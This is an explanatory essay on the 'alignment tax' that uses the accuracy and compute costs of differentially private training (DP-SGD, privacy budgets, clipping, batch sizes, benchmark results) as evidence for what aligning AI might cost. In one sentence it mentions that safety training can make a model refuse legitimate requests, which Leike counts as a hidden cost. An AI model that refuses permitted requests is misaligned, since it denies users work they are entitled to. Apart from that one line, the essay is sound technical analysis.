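# What the costs of differentially private and certifiably robust training suggest about the cost of aligning AI systems

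## What alignment overhead is and how it can be measured

Alignment overhead is the extra compute, labour and time that an aligned AI system requires, plus any performance it loses, compared with an otherwise similar unaligned one. "Aligned" means, roughly, that the system tries to do what the people it works for want. Researchers more often call this overhead the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where many of these researchers publish, point out that the word "tax" can mislead, since money is only part of what a developer gives up.

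Nobody yet knows how large the overhead will be for systems much more capable than today's. One source of evidence is the overhead of two other safety properties of machine-learning models. Differential privacy guarantees that no single training example had much influence on the model. Certified robustness guarantees that small changes to an input cannot change the model's answer. Both guarantees are mathematical, and researchers have spent years measuring how much they reduce accuracy and increase compute.

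The LessWrong entry on the term describes two extremes of alignment overhead. If alignment does not reduce performance, developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. If it eliminates all performance, the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. The entry puts the actual overhead probably somewhere in between.

Where alignment overhead lies matters because developers can refuse to accept it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They wrote that a technique with a high overhead might never be adopted, and that a loss of performance gives people a reason to use models that are unaligned but more capable.

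Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, explained the mechanism in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post from around the end of 2022. If several companies have models of about equal ability, and one loses some performance on a particular task by aligning its model more thoroughly, customers who care about that task have a reason to switch to a competitor. Businesses that rent language models over the internet can switch easily, so Leike thought that even a 10% performance loss might be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption than either. Leike acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because the products differed in other ways too (anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free).

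A monopolist would face some of the same pressure, because customers pay less for a weaker model, alignment work costs money, and each month of delay loses a month's revenue.

Developers could tolerate a far larger overhead in at least one case that Leike considers, AI systems that do alignment research and so do not compete in a market. If that research would take 1% of the development cost of the next AI system before any overhead, an overhead of 1,000% raises that to 11%, which a developer might well accept. This holds only if the performance overhead does not grow much from one generation of models to the next; otherwise the costs compound. If a single research effort could find a solution that works for all later systems, Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable, provided that humanity can raise the money in time.

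In a 2019 talk summarised in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, distinguished two responses to the overhead. One is to persuade individual developers to accept it, or help them coordinate so that they accept it together. The other is to reduce it, either by speeding up work on algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. An estimate of the overhead is useful for both, because governments and companies can see what they would be agreeing to and researchers can see which parts of it are worth trying to reduce.

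### Performance, development and delay

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which training changes to make the model better at its task. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large and general body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples or on feedback, and developers have done most of their alignment work at this stage.

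Compute is the amount of arithmetic that all this takes, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one operation on two numbers. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, because for each token the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. Ouyang and colleagues give 3,640 petaflop/s-days for the same run. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, so their figure equals 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, almost the same as the estimate.

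Leike divides the overhead into three kinds. One is performance overhead, a drop in what the model can do relative to an unaligned baseline. Researchers usually measure it as a lower score on benchmarks. InstructGPT, for instance, scored lower than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. Alignment training has sometimes raised scores instead, which makes the overhead negative.

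Development costs are the effort and money that go into aligning the model. For InstructGPT they included software, researchers' time, compute and the wages of about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that these came to between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Ouyang and colleagues report that the final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, only 1.6% of GPT-3's 3,640. If Leike's guess is anywhere near right, most of the development cost came from people and experiments, which a count of the final run's FLOPs leaves out.

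Most of this effort does not depend on the size of the model. Leike thinks that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of work, which would make the development cost a shrinking share of the total as models grow. In practice, he expects developers to spend more on aligning a larger model because more is at stake. Complexity is also part of the development cost. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes adding synthetic texts about AI to the pretraining data, counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of the technique's overhead, along with any loss of general capability. One advantage of the proposed method is that it needs no new algorithm or model design.

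The remaining kind of overhead is time to deployment, which is how long it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the first model then trains to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. These steps have to happen in order, and each may need several attempts. According to Leike, the whole process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but this had fallen to about three months by the time of his post because staff could reuse data and code. He did not expect that speedup to last, because developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, and those methods take time to build.

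Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives a much more pessimistic figure for delay. His 2017 Alignment Forum page, *Aligning adds time*, compares a careful project to build an advanced aligned AI with a hasty project that takes every shortcut, where both have the same ideas and similar computers. It proposes that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, whichever is less. That means at least one extra year if the hasty project takes two years, and at least two extra years if it takes more than four. Yudkowsky offered this as a proposition for readers to vote on. It is a judgement about systems that did not exist, whereas Leike's figures of nine months and three months are recollections of work OpenAI had done.

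An alignment method can do well on one kind of cost and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses a parallel division into performance, cost and date, and applies it to "value learning", which trains state-of-the-art AI systems to have human values. It concludes that such schemes would do very well on performance and fairly well on cost but poorly on date, because they are harder to get right. A developer in a hurry would care most about date.

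### Turning lost performance into compute

Benchmark scores have no monetary price, so Leike suggests measuring alignment overhead by the extra compute the aligned model needs at inference, when people use the finished model, to match the unaligned model's performance. If it needs T% more inference compute to do this on a task, the overhead on that task is T%.

Leike illustrates this with "best-of-n", in which the model produces n answers and some procedure picks the best one. Suppose the aligned model matches the unaligned one only if it always runs best-of-2. It then produces two answers where the unaligned model produces one, so it uses 200% of the original compute, which Leike counts as an overhead of 100%.

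In his second example, the aligned model needs best-of-4 on only 10% of tasks. The overhead is 30%, because the model produces one answer on 90% of tasks and four on the rest, using 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original compute (if all answers are about equally long). Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%, which includes the first answer on each hard task, even though the unaligned model would have had to produce that answer anyway. This is inconsistent with his first example, since counting that way would make always running best-of-2 a 200% overhead. He also counts only the extra when he calculates that 1,000% on top of 1% makes 11% for alignment research. A reader made the same correction to the 40% figure in a comment under *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a LessWrong digest of the post.

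Compute multipliers and percentage overheads are easy to confuse when comparing results from different papers. A compute multiplier is how many times as much compute the constrained model needs to match the unconstrained one, while a percentage overhead is only the additional compute. A multiplier of 1.3 is therefore an overhead of 30%, and a multiplier of 2 is an overhead of 100%.

It also matters whether the multiplier refers to inference or training compute. Leike's conversion is about inference, which a developer pays for every time someone uses the model. Training compute is a one-off expense, so the expense of doubling it is spread over far more people for a model with a billion users than for one with a thousand. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses training compute. It defines alignment overhead as the capability that a model loses, or the amount of training compute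 that would produce the same capability.

### Four ways to state the same cost

Papers on private and robust training mostly report accuracy and seldom report inference overheads. There are several ways to convert a difference in accuracy into an overhead, and a hypothetical example shows how much the result depends on the method.

Suppose an image classifier labels 98% of test images correctly, and a version that has to meet a safety requirement labels 96% correctly. Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but the error rate rises from 2% to 4%, a ratio of 2, so a hospital that used the second version would have twice as many errors to deal with.

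To express the same gap in compute, we need to know how fast errors fall as compute grows. Suppose that tenfold training compute halves the error rate, with or without the safety requirement. The constrained classifier then needs ten times the compute to get back to 98%. Suppose also that leading developers increase their compute tenfold every two years and improve nothing else. The best unconstrained classifiers then reached 96% two years ago, so the constrained one is two years behind them.

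On a harder task, with the same assumptions, the ordinary classifier might score 60% and the constrained one 58%. The gap is again two points, but it is almost zero on every other measure.

| Way of stating the cost | Easy task: 98% falls to 96% | Hard task: 60% falls to 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio of error rates | 2 | 1.05 |
| Compute multiplier | 10 | about 1.2 |
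| Time behind the unconstrained frontier | 2 years | about 7 weeks |

None of these is the true measure of overhead. Percentage points and error ratios have the advantage of coming directly from test results. A compute multiplier is closer to what a developer would have to pay, but it usually relies on a fitted curve, often extrapolated, because few people will use ten times the compute just to find out whether the gap closes. Sometimes no amount of compute would close it, and then the multiplier has no finite value. Years behind the frontier is the easiest measure to understand but probably the least stable, because the same accuracy gap equals more years when the field has been moving slowly than when it has been moving fast.

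### The baseline and the level of safety

Each of these numbers is a comparison with an unaligned model, and for alignment the right one to use is not obvious. The usual choice is the same model before safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the overhead as the pretrained model's score on a general test suite minus its score after safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses a similar definition for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, but it counts a gain as zero overhead rather than a negative number. If safety training lowers one score by three points and raises another by three, the average overhead is therefore zero by the first definition and 1.5 points by the second.

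A bigger problem is that a pretrained model is a poor product, because it continues text whether or not that helps the user. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By that measure, alignment training was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size, and the overhead was strongly negative, even though the same kind of training had lowered some benchmark scores. Leike adds that such comparisons leave out content restrictions, including refusals of legitimate requests. A commercial developer would instead be tempted to deploy a model that has been trained to be useful but has had no safety training. That model is the "otherwise similar" system in the definition, and it would have to be built specially to measure the overhead.

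The level of safety also has to be fixed, because a technique can appear to have low overhead when it achieves little. Canale defines overhead as whatever it takes to bring a model from a stated starting point to a safety target, which consists of a particular test and a tolerated rate of violations. The result therefore depends on the test, and a technique might reach the target with little overhead without fixing the failures that the test cannot detect.

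### Why look at privacy and robustness

Private and robust training largely avoid these difficulties, which is the main reason to use them as evidence. Each has an exact requirement whose strength the researcher can adjust. For differential privacy, the strength is set by the privacy budget, a pair of numbers written (ε, δ), where smaller values mean a stronger guarantee. For certified robustness, it is set by the certified radius, the size up to which any change to an input is proven to leave the model's answer the same. Two laboratories that use the same definitions and the same budget or radius are training for the same requirement, which is seldom true when two laboratories train models to be harmless.

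The baseline is also clear, because a researcher can train the same model on the same data without the privacy or robustness requirement and compare the two models on the same test. Both fields have published accuracy figures for neural networks since the second half of the 2010s, covering weak and strong guarantees and small and large models, so researchers can trace how the loss in accuracy changed as methods improved and computers became more powerful.

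## How private training works and where its costs arise

Differential privacy (DP) states the limit on any one example's influence in terms of probabilities. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one contains a single extra example. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

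Since either dataset can take the place of D, the extra example can neither raise nor lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, apart from the small allowance δ. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of 1.1, an ε of 2 allows 7.4, and an ε of 8 allows almost 3,000. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain record was in the training data, studying the model could raise that to at most 88% if ε is 2, and to 99.97% if ε is 8 (ignoring δ).

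The allowance δ covers rare results that break the limit. The usual advice is to keep δ below 1/N, where N is the number of records, because an algorithm that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with δ of about 1/N.

The privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who has unlimited computing power, full knowledge of the training algorithm and any amount of other information about the data (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022, *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*). Nothing people do with the finished model weakens the guarantee, so they can query the model as often as they like without further loss of privacy.

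### What counts as one example

Researchers have to choose the unit that the guarantee protects, and the same ε can mean very different things depending on that choice. De and colleagues protect single images, but note that protecting a whole person may be better when one person contributes several images. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) protect individuals, assuming that each contributes one sequence of text.

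*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with about one billion parameters that Google trained privately from scratch, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can hold several short documents or part of a long one. The training data contained up to seven copies of some documents, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. A standard rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of units that change together. A document with seven copies, each in its own sequence, therefore has an ε of up to 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of 1.2 million (and δ grows too). By the same rule, someone whose writing fills a thousand sequences has no meaningful guarantee.

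### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a small random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest. SGD then averages these gradients and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction.

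Most private training uses a modified version called DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) developed for neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. One step goes as follows:

1. Put each of the N training examples in the batch with probability q, so that the batch contains B = qN examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. A gradient longer than C keeps its direction but shrinks to length C, which amounts to multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, or norm.
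4. Add up the clipped gradients, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and divide by B.
5. Move the parameters in the opposite direction to the result, by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

The privacy proof depends on clipping each example's gradient to a norm of at most C. Adding or removing one example then changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and noise in proportion to C can mask the change. Without clipping, a single strange example could have a gradient of any size, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Clipping only the average would not work, because one huge gradient could already have determined its direction.

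The number σ is the noise multiplier. Dividing by B also divides the noise, so each number in the averaged gradient has noise of standard deviation σC/B. McKenna and colleagues call σ/B the noise-batch ratio. They use it because σ mostly governs privacy, while σ/B better predicts how well the model will learn.

### Privacy accounting

Every step uses the training data again. An attacker who saw the model after each update could combine the small amounts of information the updates reveal, so each step uses up some of the privacy budget. A procedure called a privacy accountant computes the total ε for a chosen δ from the noise multiplier, the sampling probability q and the number of steps T. Researchers usually fix the budget first, then look for the best combination of noise, batch size and steps within it.

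Random sampling makes each step cheaper, because any given example is probably not in the batch. Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a certain range, DP-SGD meets the budget if

σ ≥ c × q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / ε

where c is a constant. At a fixed budget and batch size, four times as many steps therefore require twice as much noise.

Better accounting can give a stronger guarantee for the same training run. Abadi and colleagues consider a run with 10,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 4 and batches of 1% of the data. The best earlier method gave an ε of about 9.34, and their new accountant gave 1.26, which reduced the permitted factor, e^ε, from about 11,000 to 3.5. Early methods therefore required more noise than necessary for a given guarantee, because their bounds were loose. Further gains from accounting are now limited, because modern accountants closely approximate the smallest ε that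 anyone could prove for this sampling and noise scheme (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024, *Subsampling is not Magic*).

Published privacy budgets can still omit the privacy lost during tuning. Private training needs a lot of tuning, and each trial run on the private data reveals a little about that data. De and colleagues say they did not count this loss.

### Why accuracy falls

Call the true average gradient of a batch g, and the average after clipping ḡ. DP-SGD moves the model according to

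g + (ḡ − g) + noise

The middle term is the bias from clipping. In a model with a single parameter, a batch of ten examples might have nine gradients of −1 and one of +12. The true average is +0.3, so ordinary training would lower the parameter slightly. If the clipping threshold C is 1, clipping shrinks the large gradient to +1 and the average becomes −0.8, so private training raises the parameter instead. More data of the same kind would not correct this.

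Raising the clipping limit C reduces the bias but increases the noise in proportion to C. De and colleagues observe that in earlier studies a wide range of small clipping limits worked about equally well, as long as researchers adjusted the learning rate to match. They infer that reducing noise may matter more than reducing bias.

Noise costs accuracy because it pushes the parameters in random directions. If the model has d parameters, the noise in the averaged gradient has a typical norm of

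√d × σ × C / B

VaultGemma's published settings include a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences. Since d is about 10⁹, whose square root is about 31,600, the noise had a norm of 31,600 × 0.614 / 517,989, or about 0.04 times the clipping limit. The averaged gradient can never be longer than the limit, and it is usually much shorter because gradients from different examples partly cancel. With the same multiplier and a batch of 1,024, the noise would be about 19 times the limit, far longer than any possible averaged gradient.

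De and colleagues found that, with careful tuning, standard large image classifiers did better under DP-SGD than small specialised ones designed for it, except under the tightest budgets. Several researchers had predicted that private training would work badly for large models, because the norm of the noise grows with √d. That norm overstates the harm because it adds up noise over all the parameters. Along any one direction, including that of the gradient, the noise in the 1,024-example case has a standard deviation of only 0.0006 times the limit. The gradient pushes the same way for many steps while the noise keeps changing direction, so much of the noise cancels out.

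Each step uses up some of the privacy budget, so this averaging does not solve the problem. Suppose the gradient stays roughly constant. Over T steps, its contributions add up in proportion to T. Independent noise of a fixed size would add up only in proportion to √T, so longer training would improve the signal-to-noise ratio. Under Abadi and colleagues' formula, however, the noise in each step must itself grow with √T. The total noise then grows with T as well, and further steps do not improve the ratio.

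De and colleagues saw the effect of this limit when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, with ε = 8 and batches of 4,096. They varied the noise multiplier, and therefore the number of steps, and retuned the learning rate each time. Accuracy was highest with a multiplier of about 3 and about 2,500 steps. With more steps, the model did worse even on its training data, whereas in ordinary training more steps almost always improve the fit to that data.

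### Why large batches help

A larger batch divides the noise by a larger number. But each example also takes part in more steps, so the noise multiplier has to rise to keep ε the same. The benefit depends on how much the multiplier rises.

Räisä and colleagues worked this out by splitting the variance of the gradient into the part from the random choice of examples and the part from the privacy noise. They proved that as the number of steps goes to infinity, the required noise multiplier becomes proportional to the batch size. In that limit, the privacy noise on the averaged gradient is the same for every batch size, so a larger batch helps only by reducing the variance from the choice of examples. With fewer steps or a weaker guarantee, the multiplier rises more slowly than the batch size, so a larger batch also reduces the privacy noise.

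VaultGemma's settings are far from the infinite limit. The figure of 19 times the clipping limit was calculated with the multiplier fixed at 0.614, but batches of 1,024 would use each sequence about 500 times less often over the same 100,000 steps, so a smaller multiplier would give the same ε. Adding up Räisä and colleagues' single-step formula over all the steps, and assuming a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, gives a rough estimate of 0.4 for that multiplier. The same method gives 0.61 for the real settings, so the estimate is probably not far off. The noise would then be about 12 times the limit instead of 19. Increasing the batch size 500-fold therefore reduced the noise about 300-fold, because the multiplier had to rise by only about 60%.

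The same effect appears in measured accuracy. When De and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 4,096 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, validation accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.0%. In ordinary training with a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches usually leave accuracy unchanged or lower it.

McKenna and colleagues calculated the noise-batch ratio for many combinations of batch size, dataset size and ε, and found diminishing returns from increasing any one of them alone. Once the noise multiplier rises almost as fast as the batch size, only more data or a weaker privacy guarantee reduces the noise much further. This is one reason private training has its own scaling laws.

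### Time and memory

Private training also takes longer per example, mainly because of clipping. Ordinary training computes the summed gradient for a whole batch in one large matrix multiplication, without storing each example's gradient in memory. DP-SGD has to compute the norm of each example's gradient so that it can clip the gradient before adding it to the sum.

The simplest solution is to store every example's gradient at once. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a one-billion-parameter model takes 4 gigabytes. Gradients for 20 examples would therefore fill an 80-gigabyte GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training), leaving no room for the model.

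Ghost clipping avoids this by computing the norm of a gradient without building the gradient. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (El Mais, Chehab and colleagues, 2026) explains the method clearly. Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their input by a table of weights. For a single input vector a, the gradient of the table is the product of a and a vector e of error signals passed back through the network. The squared norm of that gradient is ‖a‖² × ‖e‖². For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the computer can work with 10,240 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

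Once it has all the norms, it multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) and runs a second backward pass, which produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly. The usual estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token, four of them in the backward pass. A second backward pass would therefore raise the total to at most ten, an increase of 67%, not counting the compute needed for the norms.

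The calculation is more complicated for text, because each example is a sequence of tokens and its gradient is a sum over all of them. Ghost clipping then has to compare every pair of tokens, which takes memory proportional to the square of the sequence length. At 4,096 tokens, the method needs two tables of these comparisons, each with 16.8 million entries, as many as the gradient of the layer described above.

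#### Current figures

One pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as with SGD, according to earlier studies cited by Bao and Bindschaedler in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025). In 2022, De and colleagues found that each update took about nine times as long for an image classifier on Google's TPU chips. Current software can make the slowdown much smaller.

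In *FlashDP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced the slowdown by reorganising the GPU's work. Their software computes pieces of each example's gradient in the chip's small, fast memory and combines clipping with adding noise, so it neither stores the full gradients nor computes them twice. They compared it with three other methods on several sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. The results for the medium size, with four sequences per batch, were as follows (ordinary training = 1).

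| Method | Memory | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Opacus, a library that stores every gradient | 1.19 | 1.58 |
| Ghost clipping | 0.93 | 1.75 |
| Book-keeping, a faster relative of ghost clipping | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| FlashDP | 1.00 | 1.26 |

Across all the GPT-2 tests, FlashDP ran at 64% to 89% of the speed of ordinary training, so it took 12% to 56% longer. For Llama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, it reached 90% of the ordinary speed on four GPUs.

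All the private methods in this comparison clip each layer's gradient separately. This is easier than clipping the whole gradient at once, but it is a slightly different algorithm. Wang and colleagues rely partly on earlier studies to claim that layer-by-layer clipping is about as accurate.

For long sequences, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate each gradient's norm from a small number of random projections rather than computing it exactly. The extra memory then grows in proportion to the sequence length rather than its square. In tests on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with sequences of 4,096 tokens, peak memory per linear layer fell by 15% to 40%. These savings are measured against existing private training, so they can't be compared with the figures in the table. The method also needs slightly more noise, because an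 estimate that is too low lets through a gradient longer than C. At ε = 0.7, the noise multiplier rose from 4.073 to 4.354, or about 7%. Accuracy was close to that of exact clipping in most tests.

Developers do not get these improvements automatically. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary training for Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. The task was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers that people have compared. Large-scale training software usually splits a model's parameters and gradients across many GPUs, but the researchers could not combine their splitting method with per-example clipping, so each GPU had to hold the whole model. This took more than 80 gigabytes. The limitation seems to lie in the available tools, since Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter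 model privately by placing different layers on different GPUs.

Private training can also require changes to the model. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales each example's internal values using the rest of the batch. Each example then affects the gradients of others, so clipping no longer limits its influence. De and colleagues had to replace batch normalization for this reason. Many language models use a single table of weights both to read tokens and to predict them, and the simple formula for ghost clipping does not work for these models. El Mais and colleagues found that giving GPT-2 two separate tables cut memory use by over 60% and improved accuracy under DP-SGD.

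#### Overhead that engineering cannot remove

All of these are implementation overheads that arise in processing a given number of examples privately, and in the best cases better software has already removed most of them. Large batches, by contrast, require the model to process more examples, and would do so even if clipping added no overhead.

De and colleagues found that as they increased the batch size, the best number of steps fell at first and then levelled off, after which doubling the batch doubles the compute. In one experiment, they took a classifier already trained on other images and privately trained its last layer on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs. They used 4,000 steps with batches of 262,144, or roughly 800 passes through the data, far more than is usual for this kind of training.

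They also averaged the gradients of 16 randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image in a batch before clipping. The average counts as one example, so this doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but each step requires about 16 times as many gradient calculations. The averaging raised validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 78.4% at ε = 8.

Engineers can fit such large batches into limited memory by processing them in small groups, which takes longer. To train VaultGemma, Sinha and colleagues used 2,048 chips, each with a full copy of the model and room for four sequences at once. For every update, each chip processed 64 groups of four in turn, which made room for 524,288 sequences (2,048 × 4 × 64), slightly more than the expected 517,989. Faster clipping would shorten the time each group takes, but every update would still need about half a million sequences to keep the noise at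 0.04 of the clipping limit.

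## How much accuracy private training costs

Image classification has the longest record of how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. In 2022, De and colleagues published the best results at the time, which many researchers still use as a reference point. The table gives the percentage of test images that their private models labelled correctly.

| Private dataset and starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
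|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 56.8 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 | about 99 |
| ImageNet, from scratch | – | – | – | 32.4 | at least 86.7 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | 94.7 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | – |
| ImageNet, pretrained on JFT-4B | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 88.5 |

"From scratch" means training starts from random parameters, so the model learns only from the private dataset. The non-private scores in the first two rows come from *Position* by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022). They are the best anyone had achieved by training on each dataset alone, so part of each gap may come from differences between the networks. In the last row, the non-private model that scored 88.5% uses the same network as the private models.

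Private training from scratch at ε = 8 lowers accuracy by about 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and at least 54 on ImageNet. But the error rate grows by a larger factor on CIFAR-10, where the private model makes about 19 times as many errors as the best non-private model, compared with about 5 times as many on ImageNet. An ε of 8 is a weak privacy guarantee, and at the stronger ε = 1, the CIFAR-10 model mislabels 43% of the images.

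Much of the accuracy loss that researchers measured before 2022 was avoidable. The previous best result on CIFAR-10 was 71.7% at ε = 7.5, almost ten points below De and colleagues' result. Starting from a simpler setup, De and colleagues raised accuracy on held-out images from 50.8% to 79.7% under the same privacy guarantee, with larger batches, altered copies of each image and other changes. An estimate of the accuracy loss based on the simpler setup would have been more than twice as high.

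### Newer results and why they are hard to compare

On ImageNet, later work raised the best from-scratch accuracy at ε = 8 to 39.2% and then 39.39%, according to an updated version of Tramèr and colleagues' paper. Since then, several groups have tried to improve the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. *DiSK* (2024) reached 36.9% by filtering noise out of the sequence of gradients. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) reached 38.1% by updating only the parameters with the largest gradients at each step. Neither beat 39.39%, although *DP-MicroAdam* used a smaller network and much less tuning than the work that reached 39.2%.

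Such comparisons can be misleading. In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026) report that a new optimizer, DP-Muon, reached 27.3% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8, against 24.6% for DP-SGD in their own tests. But De and colleagues had already reached 32.4% with DP-SGD, using the same type of network and the same ε. The difference between the two DP-SGD results is almost three times DP-Muon's reported gain.

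The discrepancy is even larger on CIFAR-10. Shanmugam and colleagues trained a WRN-16-4 network with DP-SGD at ε = 4 and got 37% to 40% accuracy, depending on the batch size. Hudişteanu and colleagues got 62% with the same method, network and privacy budget.

DP-Muon rescales the noisy gradient of each weight matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction. The true gradient is concentrated in a few directions, while the privacy noise spreads over all of them. Rescaling helps if the batch is large enough for the true gradient's directions to stand out; otherwise it mostly amplifies noise. In Shanmugam and colleagues' most favourable test, DP-Muon beat DP-SGD by 20.9 points on CIFAR-10.

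*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) found a much smaller advantage for DP-Muon on the same dataset after tuning the learning rate and momentum separately for each optimizer and batch size. DP-Muon matched DP-SGD or did slightly better at ε = 1, 5 and 8, and the difference at ε = 3 was within the noise. The networks and training settings also differed, but a poorly tuned DP-SGD baseline probably accounts for a good part of the 20.9 points.

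Accuracy figures are also comparable only when the privacy guarantees match. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, far above De and colleagues' 73.5%, but its method protects only the images and treats the labels as public. This may be acceptable where the labels are public, but in a medical dataset the label is often the diagnosis.

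*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common protocol in which researchers report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, because nobody can say whether 90% accuracy at ε = 1 is better or worse than 95% at ε = 2. They would also state which public data and which privacy accountant they used, since a tighter accountant gives a smaller ε for the same training run.

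Even careful results may not hold in other settings. Bao and Bindschaedler tested 11 methods whose inventors had each claimed the best results so far. They reproduced all 11 in the original settings, but only seven fully delivered the claimed improvement with other datasets or networks. One reason is that the noise added for privacy makes results vary more from run to run, so a single lucky run can look like progress. Some of the apparent reduction in accuracy loss from private training is therefore specific to a few benchmarks.

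### Fine-tuning and the dispute over public data

Private training loses far less accuracy when only the last stage is private. De and colleagues started with a network trained without privacy on JFT-4B, Google's collection of about four billion labelled web images, and fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 1.8 points lower than that of the same network fine-tuned without privacy. At ε = 0.5, its accuracy was 83.8%, 4.7 points below the non-private result. The pretrained network can already recognise shapes and objects, so it needs to learn much less from the noisy gradients.

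Hudişteanu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a network pretrained on ImageNet. At ε = 8, private fine-tuning reached 97.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5% without privacy. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories and a tenth as many examples of each, accuracy was 83.6% with privacy and 90.5% without.

Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models private, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data and not the pretraining data. They give the example of Peter W., a real man whose phone number GPT-2 can complete because it appeared in a document online. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages with an ε of 0.1 and advertise the result as privacy-preserving, and the model could still output his number. He posted the number for a different purpose and never agreed to this use, and other people's data are online without their knowledge.

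They also argue that the usual benchmarks exaggerate how much pretraining helps, because the "public" and "private" images are so similar. Every category in CIFAR-10 is also in ImageNet. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web, labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without any training on that dataset, which means perfect privacy for CIFAR-10 (ε = 0). De and colleagues reached only slightly more, 96.7%, by fine-tuning with ε = 8. The JFT experiment treated JFT as public and ImageNet as private, even though researchers can download ImageNet and Google has never released JFT.

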